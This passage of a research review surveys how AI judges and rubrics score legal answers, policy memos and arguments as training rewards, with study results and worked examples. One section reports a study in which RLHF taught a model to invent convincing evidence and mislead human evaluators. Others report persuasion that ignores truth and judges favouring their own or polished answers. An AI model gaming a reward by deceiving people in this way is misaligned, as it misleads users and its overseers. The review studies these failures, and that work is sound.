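Feasibility is mostly missing from the grading criteria. The closest is the *Sci2Pol* criterion that implications should be concrete and useful, which does catch vague advice. In a brief about fossil fuel subsidies, Gemma-3-12B told policymakers to reconsider their approach and build public support. The scientists had written that more than 90% of attempts to remove these subsidies fail, and that governments should start with the most damaging fuels, especially coal. The scientists' advice is plainly better, and a judge looking for concrete steps would prefer it.

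But a concrete plan can still be impractical. A memo could name the toll, the boundary, the agency in charge and the starting date, and still recommend a scheme that stalls in the state assembly, as Bloomberg's did. Experts do notice when a plan would be hard to carry out if they can comment freely, as those who ranked the Chinese social-security proposals could.

The economist could add a criterion requiring the memo to name whoever has to approve the charge and explain why they would agree. An AI judge could check that the explanation is there. But the quality of the explanation depends on what the legislators want this year, and both the judge and the rubric may lack that information.

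Grading political judgement has the same limit. In one PolicyBench question, the model has to identify which part of Washington's housing strategy conflicts with a politician's aim of reducing reliance on government aid. The reference answer is the funding for emergency rental assistance, which a judge can easily check. But an adviser would then have to say whether to keep the funding, and nobody could write a list of key points that settles that without taking a side.

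None of these studies followed up on the advice to see whether it would work. The care-home reports might allow such a test, because inspectors sometimes return. A researcher could compare each recommendation with the next inspection of the same home, instead of with the evidence that came before it. There would be few cases, and a home can improve for other reasons, such as hiring a better manager, so it would be hard to isolate the recommendation's effect, as it is with the effect of a toll. The comparison would at least test recommendations against later conditions in the home rather than against another document.

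## Legal reasoning: rewards where some parts can be checked

Checking a text against another document settles more questions in law than in policy, because some legal documents are binding. Suppose the city's lawyer writes an opinion on whether residents can still challenge the congestion charge in court. A program can check that the statute she cites exists, that she quotes it accurately, and that she counted the days to the deadline correctly. But it can't check whether the charge is a proportionate burden on people who live just outside the zone, because a court would have to weigh their interests against everyone else's.

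A single case can contain both kinds of question. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that drafts judgments for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. The filing deadline and the appeal fee have right answers. The fee, for example, depends on the type of contract and where the authority advertised it. GPT-4.1 extracted details like these from 101 past cases with about 98% accuracy. Deciding whether the authority was entitled to reject a bid is much harder, and the Chamber's own examiners found that the models did it badly.

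Developers can also check a model's answers against the known outcomes of old cases, such as the charge, the sentence or the damages. But a model can name the winning side for bad reasons. The Chamber's entrance exam gives far less credit for the decision itself than for finding the right provisions and applying them to the facts.

### Adding a judge's mark to an answer key

One way to reward the reasoning as well is to add a judge's mark to the checkable score. Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unilaw-R1*, did this with a 7-billion-parameter model and multiple-choice questions on Chinese law. The model first learned to imitate about 17,000 worked answers, then trained with GRPO on 8,000 questions using this reward:

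reward = 0.9 × accuracy + 0.1 × format + 0.1 × legal validity

Accuracy is 1 if the chosen option matches the answer key and 0 if it doesn't. Format is 1 if the model puts its reasoning and its answer in the right places. A judge scores legal validity as 0, 1 or 2, based on how well the reasoning agrees with the reference answer. The judge's instructions also cover proper citation and the legal syllogism, which applies a general rule to the facts of the case to reach a conclusion.

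With these weights, the judge can't raise the reward for a wrong answer above the reward for a right one. A right answer gets at least 0.9 even if the judge gives it the lowest possible score, while a wrong answer gets at most 0.3.

However, the judge can have a large influence even when its weight is small, because GRPO rescales the rewards within each group. When every answer in a group is right, or every answer is wrong, the judge alone can determine what the model learns. Suppose the model writes four correct, properly formatted answers to an easy question, and the judge gives their reasoning 2, 2, 1 and 0. The rewards are 1.2, 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0, and the advantages are about 0.90, 0.90, −0.30 and −1.51. The advantages would be the same if the judge's weight were 0.001.

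GRPO raised the model's average on three Chinese legal benchmarks from 48.0% to 50.4%. On the researchers' own 800 exam questions, the model learned faster and became more accurate with the legal validity term than without it. This is evidence that the term helps a model choose the right option. The researchers acknowledge that they checked only the final answers, and no lawyers graded the reasoning, so it is unknown whether the term improves the reasoning too.

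### Scoring the parts of a legal answer separately

In September 2026, Cai, Dai and colleagues tried to define the quality of a legal answer in more detail in *LexReward*. Legal experts listed what a good answer needs, then compared models' answers with reference answers to see what was missing. Their definition has three parts. "Style" covers the language, "element" covers the people, facts, statutes and decisions that the answer should include, and "chain" covers whether the reasoning is complete, correct, well ordered and free of repetition.

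A program scores style by comparing an answer with 1,000 real Chinese judgments on features such as legal vocabulary, emotive words and sentence length. An answer that relied on an imaginary statute could score well on all of these. An AI judge with no reference answer assesses the statutes, although a program could look them up. A program checks the steps in the chain if the task prescribes them, and the judge checks them if it doesn't.

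These rubric scores often tie, so the researchers turned them into preferences by having five models answer each question and pairing higher-scoring answers with lower-scoring ones. They trained a separate reward model on the pairs for each part, then used it in GRPO to train an 8-billion-parameter model that had already learned to imitate reference answers. For comparison, they also ran GRPO with more conventional rewards, using word overlap with a reference text for style and a correct final answer for the other two parts.

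| Test | Original model | After imitation | GRPO, conventional reward | GRPO, reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style (out of 10) | 3.08 | 7.32 | 8.43 | 8.54 |
| Element (%) | 57.8 | 60.6 | 60.9 | 66.7 |
| Chain (%) | 53.6 | 56.0 | 55.3 | 56.4 |

The gain on elements is the most convincing because that test has known answers, including the applicable articles, the criminal charge and the length of the sentence. The reward model did not have those answers, yet it improved the average by 6 points over imitation. The gain on the chain is only 0.4 points, and an AI judge graded it.

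The chain test also shows a risk of rewarding only the outcome. Compared with imitation, the conventional reward raised the score for the final judgment from 36.1 to 37.6 but lowered the score for the statutory basis from 39.4 to 37.9. With the reward model, the statutory score stayed at about 39.6. Imitation had already lowered that score from the original model's 42.1, and GRPO didn't restore it.

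Experts helped write the criteria, but answer keys and automatic graders, not lawyers, scored the trained model's answers. Each GRPO run also trained for only one part of quality. Merging the three reward models into one lowered accuracy at recognising authentic legal style from 81.75% to 69.75%, where guessing would give 50%. A developer who wants one model to improve in all three ways would still have to work out how to combine the rewards.

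*LegalEvolver* (2026) also uses a mixed reward, in this case for legal research, adding a rubric score to the usual rewards for outcome and format. Whenever the model being trained uses one of four legal search tools, a strong model grades that search with one of 12 rubrics, chosen according to the tool and the purpose of the search. An attempt with no searches gets no rubric reward, which should discourage answering from memory but might also encourage unnecessary searches.

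### Two benchmarks called LegalRewardBench

Two research groups published benchmarks named LegalRewardBench in September and October 2026. Both test how well a grader picks the better of two legal answers, but they define "better" differently, and different people checked the labels.

*LegalRewardBench* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), the October benchmark, covers Chinese law, from reciting statutes to drafting indictments. Annotators with legal knowledge wrote a rubric for each question, and a program or a model used it to score answers from about 30 models. Human annotators then checked each pair of answers and kept only the 1,331 pairs where they agreed with the automatic scoring about which answer was better.

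Claude Opus 4.7 picked the better answer 86.9% of the time, compared with 78.3% for the best model fine-tuned for grading. Huang and colleagues recommend using strong general models to judge legal answers, but much of those models' lead may come from their size. The general model Qwen3-8B scored 75.7%, and a reward model built on it scored 78.1%, so fine-tuning helped between models of the same size.

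The researchers trained their own legal grader from Qwen3-8B on about 39,000 pairs, with mixed results. A version that wrote out its judgement reached 79.0%, but one that returned only a number fell to 73.0%. Giving the untrained model a reference answer raised it to 82.3%, higher than either trained version.

Reference answers helped most where the law gives a fairly definite result. On decision tasks, such as predicting a sentence or the outcome of a case, a reference raised Claude Opus 4.7's score from 87.5% to 96.1%. On drafting tasks, its score rose only from 82.7% to 85.5%, and two of the five models tested got worse. There were only 124 drafting pairs, but the pattern makes sense because a defence pleading can be good without resembling the reference.

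Having the judges write their own rubrics before comparing answers made little difference for four of the five models and lowered the fifth's score by nearly 9 points. The researchers suspect that these rubrics were too generic.

When various graders picked the best of four answers by a small model, their October ranking on this benchmark closely matched the quality of the answers they chose. But the gains were modest (from 51.0 to 54.3 with the best grader), and choosing among four ordinary answers tests a grader less severely than training a model against it does.

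The September benchmark, from *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (Franzone, Noël and colleagues, 2026), tests whether a grader prefers answers that stick to the evidence. The researchers gave four models 100 expert-written questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. They paired each question with several sets of passages, only some of which included the passage needed to answer it. When that passage was missing, they ranked declining to answer above answering. When it was present, they preferred answers that were faithful to it, legally correct and complete.

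An AI judge labelled the answers, and the researchers turned its labels into 1,220 pairs. When they rebuilt the pairs using three other AI judges, 91.7% kept the same preference. The questions and reference answers came from experts, but no lawyer checked the labels. The researchers acknowledge that agreement among models can't replace such a check.

Their first attempt to train a grader on these pairs raised the score of Ministral-8B, a small general model, only from 59.3% to 61.9%. Length seems to have been the problem. A correct refusal was often much shorter than the unsupported answer it was paired with, while a complete answer could be longer than an incomplete one. The usual scoring method made this worse because it adds up the logarithm of each word's probability, so every extra word lowers the total. If each word contributes about −0.5, a 20-word refusal scores −10 and a 200-word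 answer scores −100, regardless of which one the evidence supports.

Franzone and colleagues then rewrote the refusals and bad answers to be closer to good answers in length and structure, while keeping their faults. Training on the rewritten pairs raised accuracy to 81.8%, and adding general pairs about grounding raised it to 84.9%. Some of the gain may come from the model recognising the wording of the rewritten refusals, which followed templates. Still, the gain of about 20 points suggests that the original pairs had taught the model very little about evidence.

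The training carried over to some American law. Before it, Ministral-8B almost always favoured "yes" on questions about housing statutes, so it got every "yes" question right and almost every "no" question wrong. Afterwards it got 60.7% of the "yes" questions and 74.2% of the "no" questions right. On bar exam questions, which involve more complicated legal reasoning, it rose only from 56.4% to 60.7%, well within the margin of error. The researchers didn't test whether the training helps a model write better legal answers.

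### An AI examiner and the official committee

The task in both benchmarks is to pick the better of two answers. The Polish study, from November 2025, compared an AI judge's marks out of 100 with those of the official examiners.

Three models took the Chamber's 2025 entrance exam under the same time limits as human candidates. On the multiple-choice section, GPT-4.1 got 74% and Bielik, a small Polish model, got 70%, while Claude 4 Sonnet ran out of time after 30 of the 50 questions and got 20 right. The models then wrote judgments in a procurement dispute. The examining committee marked these by its usual standards, and GPT-4o marked them using criteria taken from the official documents.

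| Criterion (maximum) | GPT-4.1: committee / GPT-4o | Claude 4 Sonnet: committee / GPT-4o | Bielik: committee / GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction of the judgment (20) | 18 / 15 | 10 / 18 | 1 / 15 |
| Use of legal provisions (30) | 0 / 28 | 0 / 28 | 0 / 28 |
| Analysis of the facts (30) | 5 / 27 | 8 / 27 | 4 / 25 |
| Logic (10) | 7 / 10 | 5 / 9 | 0 / 9 |
| **Total for substance (90)** | **30 / 80** | **23 / 82** | **5 / 77** |

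After adding up to 10 points for language, the committee gave GPT-4.1 a total of 37 and Claude 30, well below the pass mark of 50. GPT-4o gave them 88 and 90. Very little of the disagreement was about language, for which the committee gave both models 7 out of 10 and GPT-4o gave both 8.

If GPT-4o had scored every answer too high by the same amount, the error would cancel out in GRPO, but the amount varied. Its score was 51 points above the committee's for GPT-4.1 and 60 points above for Claude, which reversed the order of the two models. On substance, it put Bielik only 3 points behind GPT-4.1, while the committee put Bielik 25 points behind and found no coherent legal argument in its text. On legal provisions, which all three models failed completely, GPT-4o gave each of them 28 out of 30. A developer tracking that score during training would conclude that the models had almost nothing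 left to learn about applying the law.

The committee found that Claude had cited articles that don't exist. A program with access to the statutes could have caught this. Karp and colleagues say that GPT-4o received the marking instructions and the judgment, but they don't mention giving it the statutes or a model answer. Without the statutes, it could tell whether a citation looked right but couldn't check whether the article existed.

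The study covers only one exam and three judgments, and its AI judge is now old. The committee probably also knew that it was marking work by machines. But strict marking is unlikely to explain a difference of 28 points out of 30 on every judgment.

Differences between the tasks may explain why the Polish result seems to conflict with the contract law study, in which professors preferred models' answers to their colleagues' about three-quarters of the time. The professors read explanations of about 90 words for students, while the Polish committee read whole judgments, where a mistake about procedure or costs can undo the rest. The models in the contract law study also only had to beat answers that professors had written in about three minutes, but those in the Polish study had to find and apply the rules of a specialised field in Polish.

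The experts also judged different things. Each professor chose between two answers, and the chosen one could still be inadequate. The committee decided whether each judgment met a fixed standard, and a fundamental error disqualified a judgment whatever its marks. The two groups could therefore both be right. An AI judge in the contract law study matched the professors' majority well, but it too only had to choose between two short answers, whereas GPT-4o had to know what an adequate judgment required.

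### When every claim has support

The marking in *DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) suggests how an AI judge could do better. In this benchmark, a model interviews a simulated client for up to ten turns and then writes a legal memo. The cases come from published Chinese and American court opinions. Legal experts used each opinion to separate what the client believes from what the court found, and to list the specific issues the memo should resolve.

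A panel of up to three newer AI judges, given both versions of the facts, marks the memo. On 422 items from the experts' lists, the panel agreed with legal experts 95.5% of the time, with a kappa of 0.848. The models differ from the one in the Polish study, so this agreement can't be attributed to the specific criteria alone. Still, a judge can more easily check that a memo considers whether a bonus has a basis in the contract than that it uses "applicable laws" in general.

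The panel also checks whether the client's answers support the memo's claims. GPT-5.5, the best of the 26 models tested, scored 0.934 on this check but 0.562 on legal reasoning, which combines how well a memo handles the facts and whether it resolves the issues.

In one dispute over performance pay, Claude Opus 4.6's memo got a perfect score for supported claims and zero for resolving the legal issues, so a reward based only on supported claims would have given it full marks. The model had accepted the client's theory that the employer had underpaid his wages, and gathered facts that fitted it. It hadn't first established whether the contract or company policy entitled him to the bonus, or whether a later employer in the same group was a separate company.

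A policy memo could fail in the same way if it faithfully repeated a transport department's briefing but never addressed whether a toll suited the problem. An AI judge could catch this if an expert had listed the questions the memo needed to address. The legal experts could start their lists from a court's reasoning about the same dispute, but the economist has no such ruling and has to decide for herself which questions matter.

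## Argument quality: rewarding sound reasoning rather than persuasion

A memo can address every question on the economist's list and still be badly argued. She could ask the judge to reward good arguments directly, but she would first have to decide what makes an argument good. Researchers who study argument usually name three standards, and the best argument by one can be the worst by another.

### Logic, rhetoric and dialectic

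*Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin, 2026) uses the 2017 scheme of Henning Wachsmuth and colleagues, which assesses an argument's logic, rhetoric and dialectic. Logic covers whether the premises are believable, relevant to the conclusion and sufficient to establish it. Rhetoric covers whether the argument moves its audience, which depends on the author's credibility, the emotional appeal, the tone, the clarity and the order of the points. Dialectic covers whether the argument helps to settle a disagreement, partly by answering objections.

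Suppose the economist reads two short arguments for the congestion charge:

- Argument A: "Traffic in the centres of three similar cities sped up after they began charging, and sped up less in cities that didn't. Our centre is congested for the same reasons, so a charge would probably help here."
- Argument B: "Every morning, ambulances wait behind cars with one person in them. Opponents call the charge a tax on the poor, but most of our poorest households don't own a car. Let the ambulances through."

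A is better on logic, because B never shows that a charge would remove the cars. B is probably better on rhetoric. It is also better on dialectic, because it answers an objection and A doesn't mention any.

Suppose a grader gives argument A marks of 8, 4 and 3 out of 10 for logic, rhetoric and dialectic, and gives argument B marks of 4, 8 and 6. B wins on a plain average, by 6 to 5. If logic counts for half, A wins by 5.75 to 5.5. A judge that returns only an overall mark weights these qualities without disclosing how, and so does an expert who records only that she preferred B. The right weights depend on the document's purpose. A campaign leaflet needs rhetoric, while a memo for an undecided reader mostly needs logic and dialectic. Rhetoric still needs some weight in the memo, since it includes clarity and a sensible order.

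### Twelve models judge short arguments

Ocampo and colleagues tested whether language models can judge the three dimensions separately. They used 1,271 arguments from online debates on 20 topics, most of them a few sentences long. For each of 13,952 pairs, a crowdworker had chosen the better argument on each dimension or called a tie. Twelve open models with 7 to 104 billion parameters judged the same pairs. The researchers then used the Bradley-Terry model to turn both sets of verdicts into rankings.

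Llama-70B, shown three example comparisons, came closest to the human verdicts:

| | Logic | Rhetoric | Dialectic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement if a judge always picks the first argument | 48.3% | 45.6% | 46.8% |
| Agreement of Llama-70B | 53.0% | 52.8% | 53.0% |
| Correlation of Llama-70B's ranking with the human ranking | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.46 |

The researchers report a kappa of 0.493 and call the agreement moderate. But they also report a kappa of 0.41 to 0.44 for always picking the first argument, which should score 0, so their figure can't be an ordinary kappa. Humans chose the first argument about 47% of the time and the second about 40%, and called the rest ties. A judge that picked verdicts at random in those proportions would agree with them about 40% of the time, so 53% agreement is a kappa of only about 0.2.

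The rankings match human judgments better than the verdicts on single pairs do, probably because each argument appears in about 22 comparisons and some of the errors cancel out. Only one crowdworker judged each pair, so nobody knows how often two people would have agreed, and it is unclear how much better any judge could do.

The near-identical results across dimensions could mean that the three are equally hard to judge, which is how Ocampo and colleagues read them, or that Llama-70B was judging much the same thing each time. The researchers asked it which argument was "logically stronger", for example, but didn't tell it to ignore the other dimensions, and they acknowledge that it might have rewarded confident phrasing as logic. An economist who wanted to reward logic alone would first need to check which explanation is right, perhaps with pairs like A and B, where the better argument depends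 on the dimension being judged.

Ocampo and colleagues also ran each comparison three times and describe the verdicts as stable. They report that at most 7.75% of cases yielded different labels, but this counts only pairs on which all three runs differed. Mistral-22B, the model with the 7.75% figure, gave the same verdict in all three runs on just 35% of pairs. Most of the small models never changed a verdict between runs. These included Olmo2-7B, whose rankings had almost no relation to the human ones, apparently because it favoured whichever argument came second.

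### A model rewarded by its own verdicts

These models are already old, and none of them was used to train another model. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) used argument quality as the training reward. They hoped that a model that learned to argue well about moral questions would also learn to judge them well.

The Google DeepMind researchers took 185 dilemmas from *Les Misérables*, *Pride and Prejudice*, *Moby-Dick* and *Crime and Punishment*. A large model translated each dilemma into logical statements, and a program checked that a person could fulfil either of its two duties but not both. This check was meant to stop the trained model from earning a reward by proposing an easy compromise. The 156 dilemmas that passed became 780 prompts, because the trained model had to argue each one from five ethical frameworks, including utilitarianism.

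The trained model was a version of Google's Gemma 4 with about 4 billion effective parameters. It wrote eight answers to each prompt, then compared every pair of them itself, using 15 questions about logic, rhetoric and dialectic. It picked a winner on each dimension and overall, but only the overall verdict counted towards the reward.

The model judged each pair of answers in both orders, and the researchers scored the pair as a tie if the winner changed with the order. Eight answers make 28 pairs, so each prompt required 56 verdicts, and one pass through the prompts required about 43,000. The researchers converted the verdicts into scores using a version of the Bradley-Terry model that allows for ties, and they penalized answers longer than the group's average.

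### Checking the judge against people

To test whether the judge's preferences between arguments were similar to people's, De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues used IBM-ArgQ, a collection of short arguments that crowdworkers had rated for quality. They drew 15,000 pairs, 1,000 on each of 15 topics, and again presented each pair in both orders. They also tested a 31-billion-parameter Gemma as a judge, although they did not use it to give rewards.

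When a judge picked the same argument in both orders, the small judge agreed with people's preference 78.5% of the time and the large judge 80.4%. For both judges, agreement was close to chance when people had rated the two arguments about equally, and more than 93% when people strongly preferred one.

So the judges look almost equally good until one counts the pairs they failed to settle:

| | Small judge | Small judge after training | Large judge |
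|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict changed with the order | 29.9% | 38.5% | 10.3% |
| Judge called a tie | 3.6% | 8.8% | 0.4% |
| Total unsettled | 33.5% | 47.3% | 10.7% |

Over all the pairs, the small judge consistently picked the people's favourite only about 52% of the time, against 72% for the large one.

The small judge left the most pairs unsettled on logic and the fewest on rhetoric, while the large judge did the opposite. When the small judge reached a clear overall verdict, its verdict on rhetoric agreed with the overall one 94% of the time and its verdict on logic 82%. For the large judge, the figures were 89% for rhetoric and 99% for logic. It seems easier for a small model to tell which argument is more persuasive than which is better reasoned.

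On the answers the model wrote during training, the overall reward followed the small judge's verdicts on dialectic most closely (a correlation of 0.94), then logic (0.68), then rhetoric (0.53). The check on human arguments had suggested that the judge would reward rhetoric, so it failed to predict what the judge would favour in the model's own writing. These correlations depend on the judge's own labels, though, and could look the same if the judge labelled a firm tone as a good answer to objections.

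The writer and the judge shared one set of parameters, so training changed both. On pairs that the judge could decide both times, it agreed with people as often after training as before. But the trained judge left far more pairs undecided, as the table shows, and those count as ties in training.

### Decisive but pliable

The model's answers became more prescriptive between its first and second passes through the dilemmas. "Must" and "should" became 24 to 49% more common, depending on the ethical framework, and no other style feature the researchers measured was more strongly linked to the reward. "Because" became rarer under all five frameworks, while words such as "thus" became more common overall. This shift would be worrying in a policy memo, where the evidence often comes after "because".

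De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues then gave the model three sets of moral questions that it hadn't trained on:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Changes its verdict when two options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Gives indirect or hedged advice | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Sides with the narrator in both versions of a conflict | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
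| Picks the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The researchers call the model "decisive" because it commits to an answer and keeps to it when someone rearranges the question (the first two rows). They call it "pliable" because it still takes the side of whoever is telling the story and became more willing to accept the premises in the question (the next two rows). Suppose an official asks how large a compensation fund the city needs, "given that the charge will empty our shops". A decisive but pliable model would recommend a figure and defend it firmly, without asking whether the shops would empty.

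A developer who tested only for consistency would have recorded a success. But consistency is easy to get, even without training. Four well-chosen examples in the prompt cut the changed verdicts to 2.1% but also raised acceptance of the user's framing to 29%.

The evidence for pliability is weaker than the evidence for decisiveness. The model itself scored the rows on hedging and framing. When the large Gemma rescored the same answers, the rate at which the model accepted the user's framing was 54.3% before training and 58.6% after. The rate rose under both judges, but their rates differ by a factor of ten. The fall on fables is only 3 points.

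The training prompts may also explain part of the result. Each one told the model to resolve the dilemma strictly within one framework and give a clear recommendation, so a more decisive model was following instructions. The dilemmas also presented their facts as settled, which probably gave the model little practice at questioning premises. A reward for argument quality might work better if the prompts contained false premises and the judge gave credit for spotting them.

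De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained one size of model and ran each version of the training once. Two variants, one with invented dilemmas and one that also trained the model's private reasoning, showed the same split between consistency and judgement. No run used a separate judge, so the results can't show whether self-judging caused the split or whether any reward for argument quality would have the same effect. No person read the trained model's arguments to check whether they had improved.

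### When people give the approval

Using people as judges would stop a model from marking its own work, but people can also approve of bad arguments. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, that rewarding human approval in training can teach a model to mislead people.

Researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to answer questions about long passages. Each question had two answers, and the model had to choose one and argue for it. A reward model that imitated human evaluations provided the reward. Afterwards, 35 people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes per question to read the argument, consult the passage and decide which answer was right.

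Training made people approve the model's answers more often but barely made the answers more accurate. In one version of the experiment, people accepted 41% of wrong answers before the model was trained and 65% after. Their overall error rate rose from 43% to 58.5%, which is worse than random guessing. A second version, with a reward model based on the preferences of chatbot users, gave a similar result.

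The model also invented evidence before training, but some of it was nonsensical or irrelevant. After training, the invented evidence was more convincing. On a question about open-access journals, the model invented a quotation full of economic statistics, and an evaluator wrote that the statistics showed the answer was correct. The model also stopped contradicting itself, and its causal errors became subtler. This is a problem for the economist's criterion on unsupported causal claims, because training removes the errors that a reader would catch and leaves the others.

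When the researchers rewarded correct answers directly, accuracy improved, and the model misled people far less often when it was wrong. This suggests that rewarding approval caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself. The models are very old, and three minutes is a short time to check a long passage. An economist with several hours would catch more errors, though busy officials may not spend much longer than three minutes on a memo.

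### How many claims, and how many true ones

Newer models are much more persuasive. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems and people tried to change British participants' views on political issues through written conversations. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The debaters shifted these ratings by 8.3 points compared with a neutral chat, and the AI systems shifted them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

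The AI systems' lead seems to come from the volume of text they produced. They wrote 294 words per reply, while the debaters wrote 54. When the researchers held an AI system to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. It also made fewer checkable claims, down from about 37 per conversation to 12, and participants rated its arguments about 12 points weaker on a 100-point scale. Using those ratings to judge argument quality would therefore partly reward the number of claims the system made.

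Whether the claims were true made little difference to how persuasive they were. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, and the number of accurate claims for 75%. Participants were hardly more likely to think a partner had made things up when more of its claims were false (a correlation of 0.05). With only 13 groups, these figures can't prove that extra claims cause persuasion, but they show that participants weren't discounting false claims.

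In a separate experiment, an AI system increased donations to Save the Children, relative to a neutral chat, by more than three times as much as professional canvassers did. The AI systems' effect on political views fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the effect on donations was no longer detectable after four and a half months. This decline is reassuring for politics but irrelevant to training, because an evaluator normally records a preference straight after reading, when the effect is strongest.

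Hackenburg and colleagues didn't train any models, and their participants weren't experts. The AI systems' lead over human persuaders was smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points versus 7.0), so an economist judging memos about tolls would probably be harder to sway, though perhaps not by much. Persuasion can also come from good information, and some of the systems were more accurate on average than the human persuaders. The danger of using approval as a reward is that true and false claims can both raise it, so training would do little to favor the true ones, which take more work to find.

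### Letting an opponent answer

Some researchers reply that a second model should help the judge evaluate a persuasive argument, either by arguing the other side in a debate or by questioning the first model in cross-examination. A flaw that is hard to find in a long memo is often easy to check once someone points it out. The economist might never notice that the revenue estimate on page 2 includes drivers whom page 9 exempts, but if an opposing model quotes both pages, she can confirm the mistake in a minute. A judge much weaker than the model that wrote the memo could perhaps do the same.

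Whether an opponent helps the judge depends mainly on whether a bad argument is easier to expose than to defend. Invented evidence probably is, because the opponent can point out that the quotation isn't in the passage. A subtle causal error is harder to expose, because the opponent has to explain why the reasoning fails, the author will have a fluent reply, and the judge then has to choose between two explanations it can't fully assess. The opponent can also invent a flaw in a sound memo. If the judge is swayed by the number of claims, both sides need the same length limit.

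Wen and colleagues list debate among the possible aids for human evaluators, citing a 2024 paper by Khan and colleagues whose title states that debating with more persuasive models leads to more truthful answers. They also object that most work on such aids hadn't tested them on subtle, misleading errors, which are the ones that matter here. Their own experiment doesn't show whether debate helps, because their evaluators heard only one side, as did the participants in the persuasion study. The moral arguments competed for a reward but included no rebuttals of one another, so the judge had to find every flaw itself.

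For policy memos, a developer could run the missing test fairly cheaply. Economists would plant faults in some memos, such as an invented source or a before-and-after change presented as the effect of a toll, and leave others sound. Other economists and the AI judge would then assess the memos with and without a cross-examiner. The developer would need to count both the faults they catch and the sound memos that the cross-examiner persuades them to reject. If memos differ only in how they weigh a slower drive in the Bronx against a faster one into Manhattan, the developer would need to treat them separately, because a cross-examiner can expose that choice but can't show that it is a mistake.

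## Style over substance: when length and polish raise the mark

A cross-examiner can expose an invented source, but a memo with no false claims can still get too high a mark. Suppose two memos make the same case for the congestion charge, but one has longer sentences, tidy headings and a more confident tone. If the judge prefers that one, a model trained on its marks will learn to write that way whether or not its analysis improves.

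### Where the bias comes from

Polish and quality go together in most of the text an AI judge learned from. A transport department that spends a year on a study usually has someone edit the report, and a careless analyst tends to write carelessly. A judge can therefore predict quality fairly well from the writing, which is much easier to assess than the analysis.

In *Man vs. machine*, Keenan, Karachiwalla and colleagues (2026) describe polish as a signal of effort. Making research readable used to take time, and people with weak findings had less reason to put in that time. Language models now make readable prose almost effortless to produce, so polish is a much weaker signal, but a judge trained on older text will still rely on it.

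The bias takes several forms, and a memo on the charge could profit from any of them:

| Feature | How a memo could gain marks from it |
|---|---|
| Length | It gives the same traffic estimate in the summary, the body and the conclusion. |
| Vocabulary | It writes "modal displacement" for people switching to the bus. |
| Headings and bullets | It puts three options under bold headings but never compares them. |
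| Confident tone | It writes that the charge "will" cut traffic when the evidence supports "probably". |
| Dense citation | It cites eight studies of tolls, none of which supports its revenue figure. |
| The judge's own phrasing | It reads like something the judge would have written. |

*Judging the Judges* (2026) gave five AI judges pairs of answers with identical content, one in plain prose and one with headings and bullets. On a sample of 30 pairs, four of the judges preferred the formatted version 73 to 97% of the time, while two people preferred it 57% of the time on average. Headings help a busy official find the cost of a scheme, which justifies a mild preference for them but not one as strong as 97%.

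Length may affect marks less than is commonly thought. In the same study, every judge was much less biased towards longer answers than towards formatting. *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025) found that factual errors cut scores sharply when judges had a detailed rubric, while padding barely changed them. This is encouraging for the economist, although a planted factual error is probably easier to spot than a weak causal argument.

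Confidence is harder to separate from content. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 machine-learning papers in more and less confident wording, then asked six AI reviewers to score them. The reviewers consistently gave the more confident versions higher scores. Whether the English read like a native speaker's affected the scores much less.

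But the cautious versions had unusually many hedges, about 14 per 1,000 words, compared with 1.5 in the originals and 0.8 in the confident versions. The reviewers may therefore have been penalising heavy hedging more than rewarding confidence. In a memo, a hedge can also be part of the substance. "Will cut traffic" and "will probably cut traffic" are different forecasts, and the economist wants the judge to prefer whichever the evidence supports.

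Judges also favour their own answers, even on objective criteria. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested judges on criteria that a program could check. When an answer failed a criterion, a judge could be over 50% more likely to pass it wrongly if the judge had written the answer. On HealthBench, this bias shifted models' scores by up to 10 points.

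Hiding the author's name doesn't solve the problem. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which tested eight judges on medical answers, revealing which model had written each answer changed the bias by only about 8%, and in fact reduced it. The judges seem to like their own kind of answer without needing to know whose it is. In GRPO, drafts that happened to sound more like the judge would gain an advantage over the rest. (This differs from the PolicyBench result, where models' rankings changed with the model that wrote the questions.)

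### The Cambridge study

A Cambridge-led project called OpRaise tested AI graders on long pieces of real student work. OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment* (May 2026) reported results for 761 psychology essays by 125 students at Cambridge, Nottingham and Manchester Metropolitan universities. Examiners had already marked the essays for the students' degrees, and Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash marked them again. Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues published the full analysis in October 2026 in *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*.

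The researchers tried 27 prompts with each model on a fifth of the essays. The prompts varied in three ways:

- The model saw none of the university's rubric, a summary of the grade boundaries, or all of it.
- It received no information about the usual spread of marks, the spread itself, or the spread plus a warning against bunching marks in the middle.
- It gave a mark directly, worked through the criteria one by one, or chose a degree class before choosing a mark.

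Each model then marked the remaining essays with the prompt that had worked best for it.

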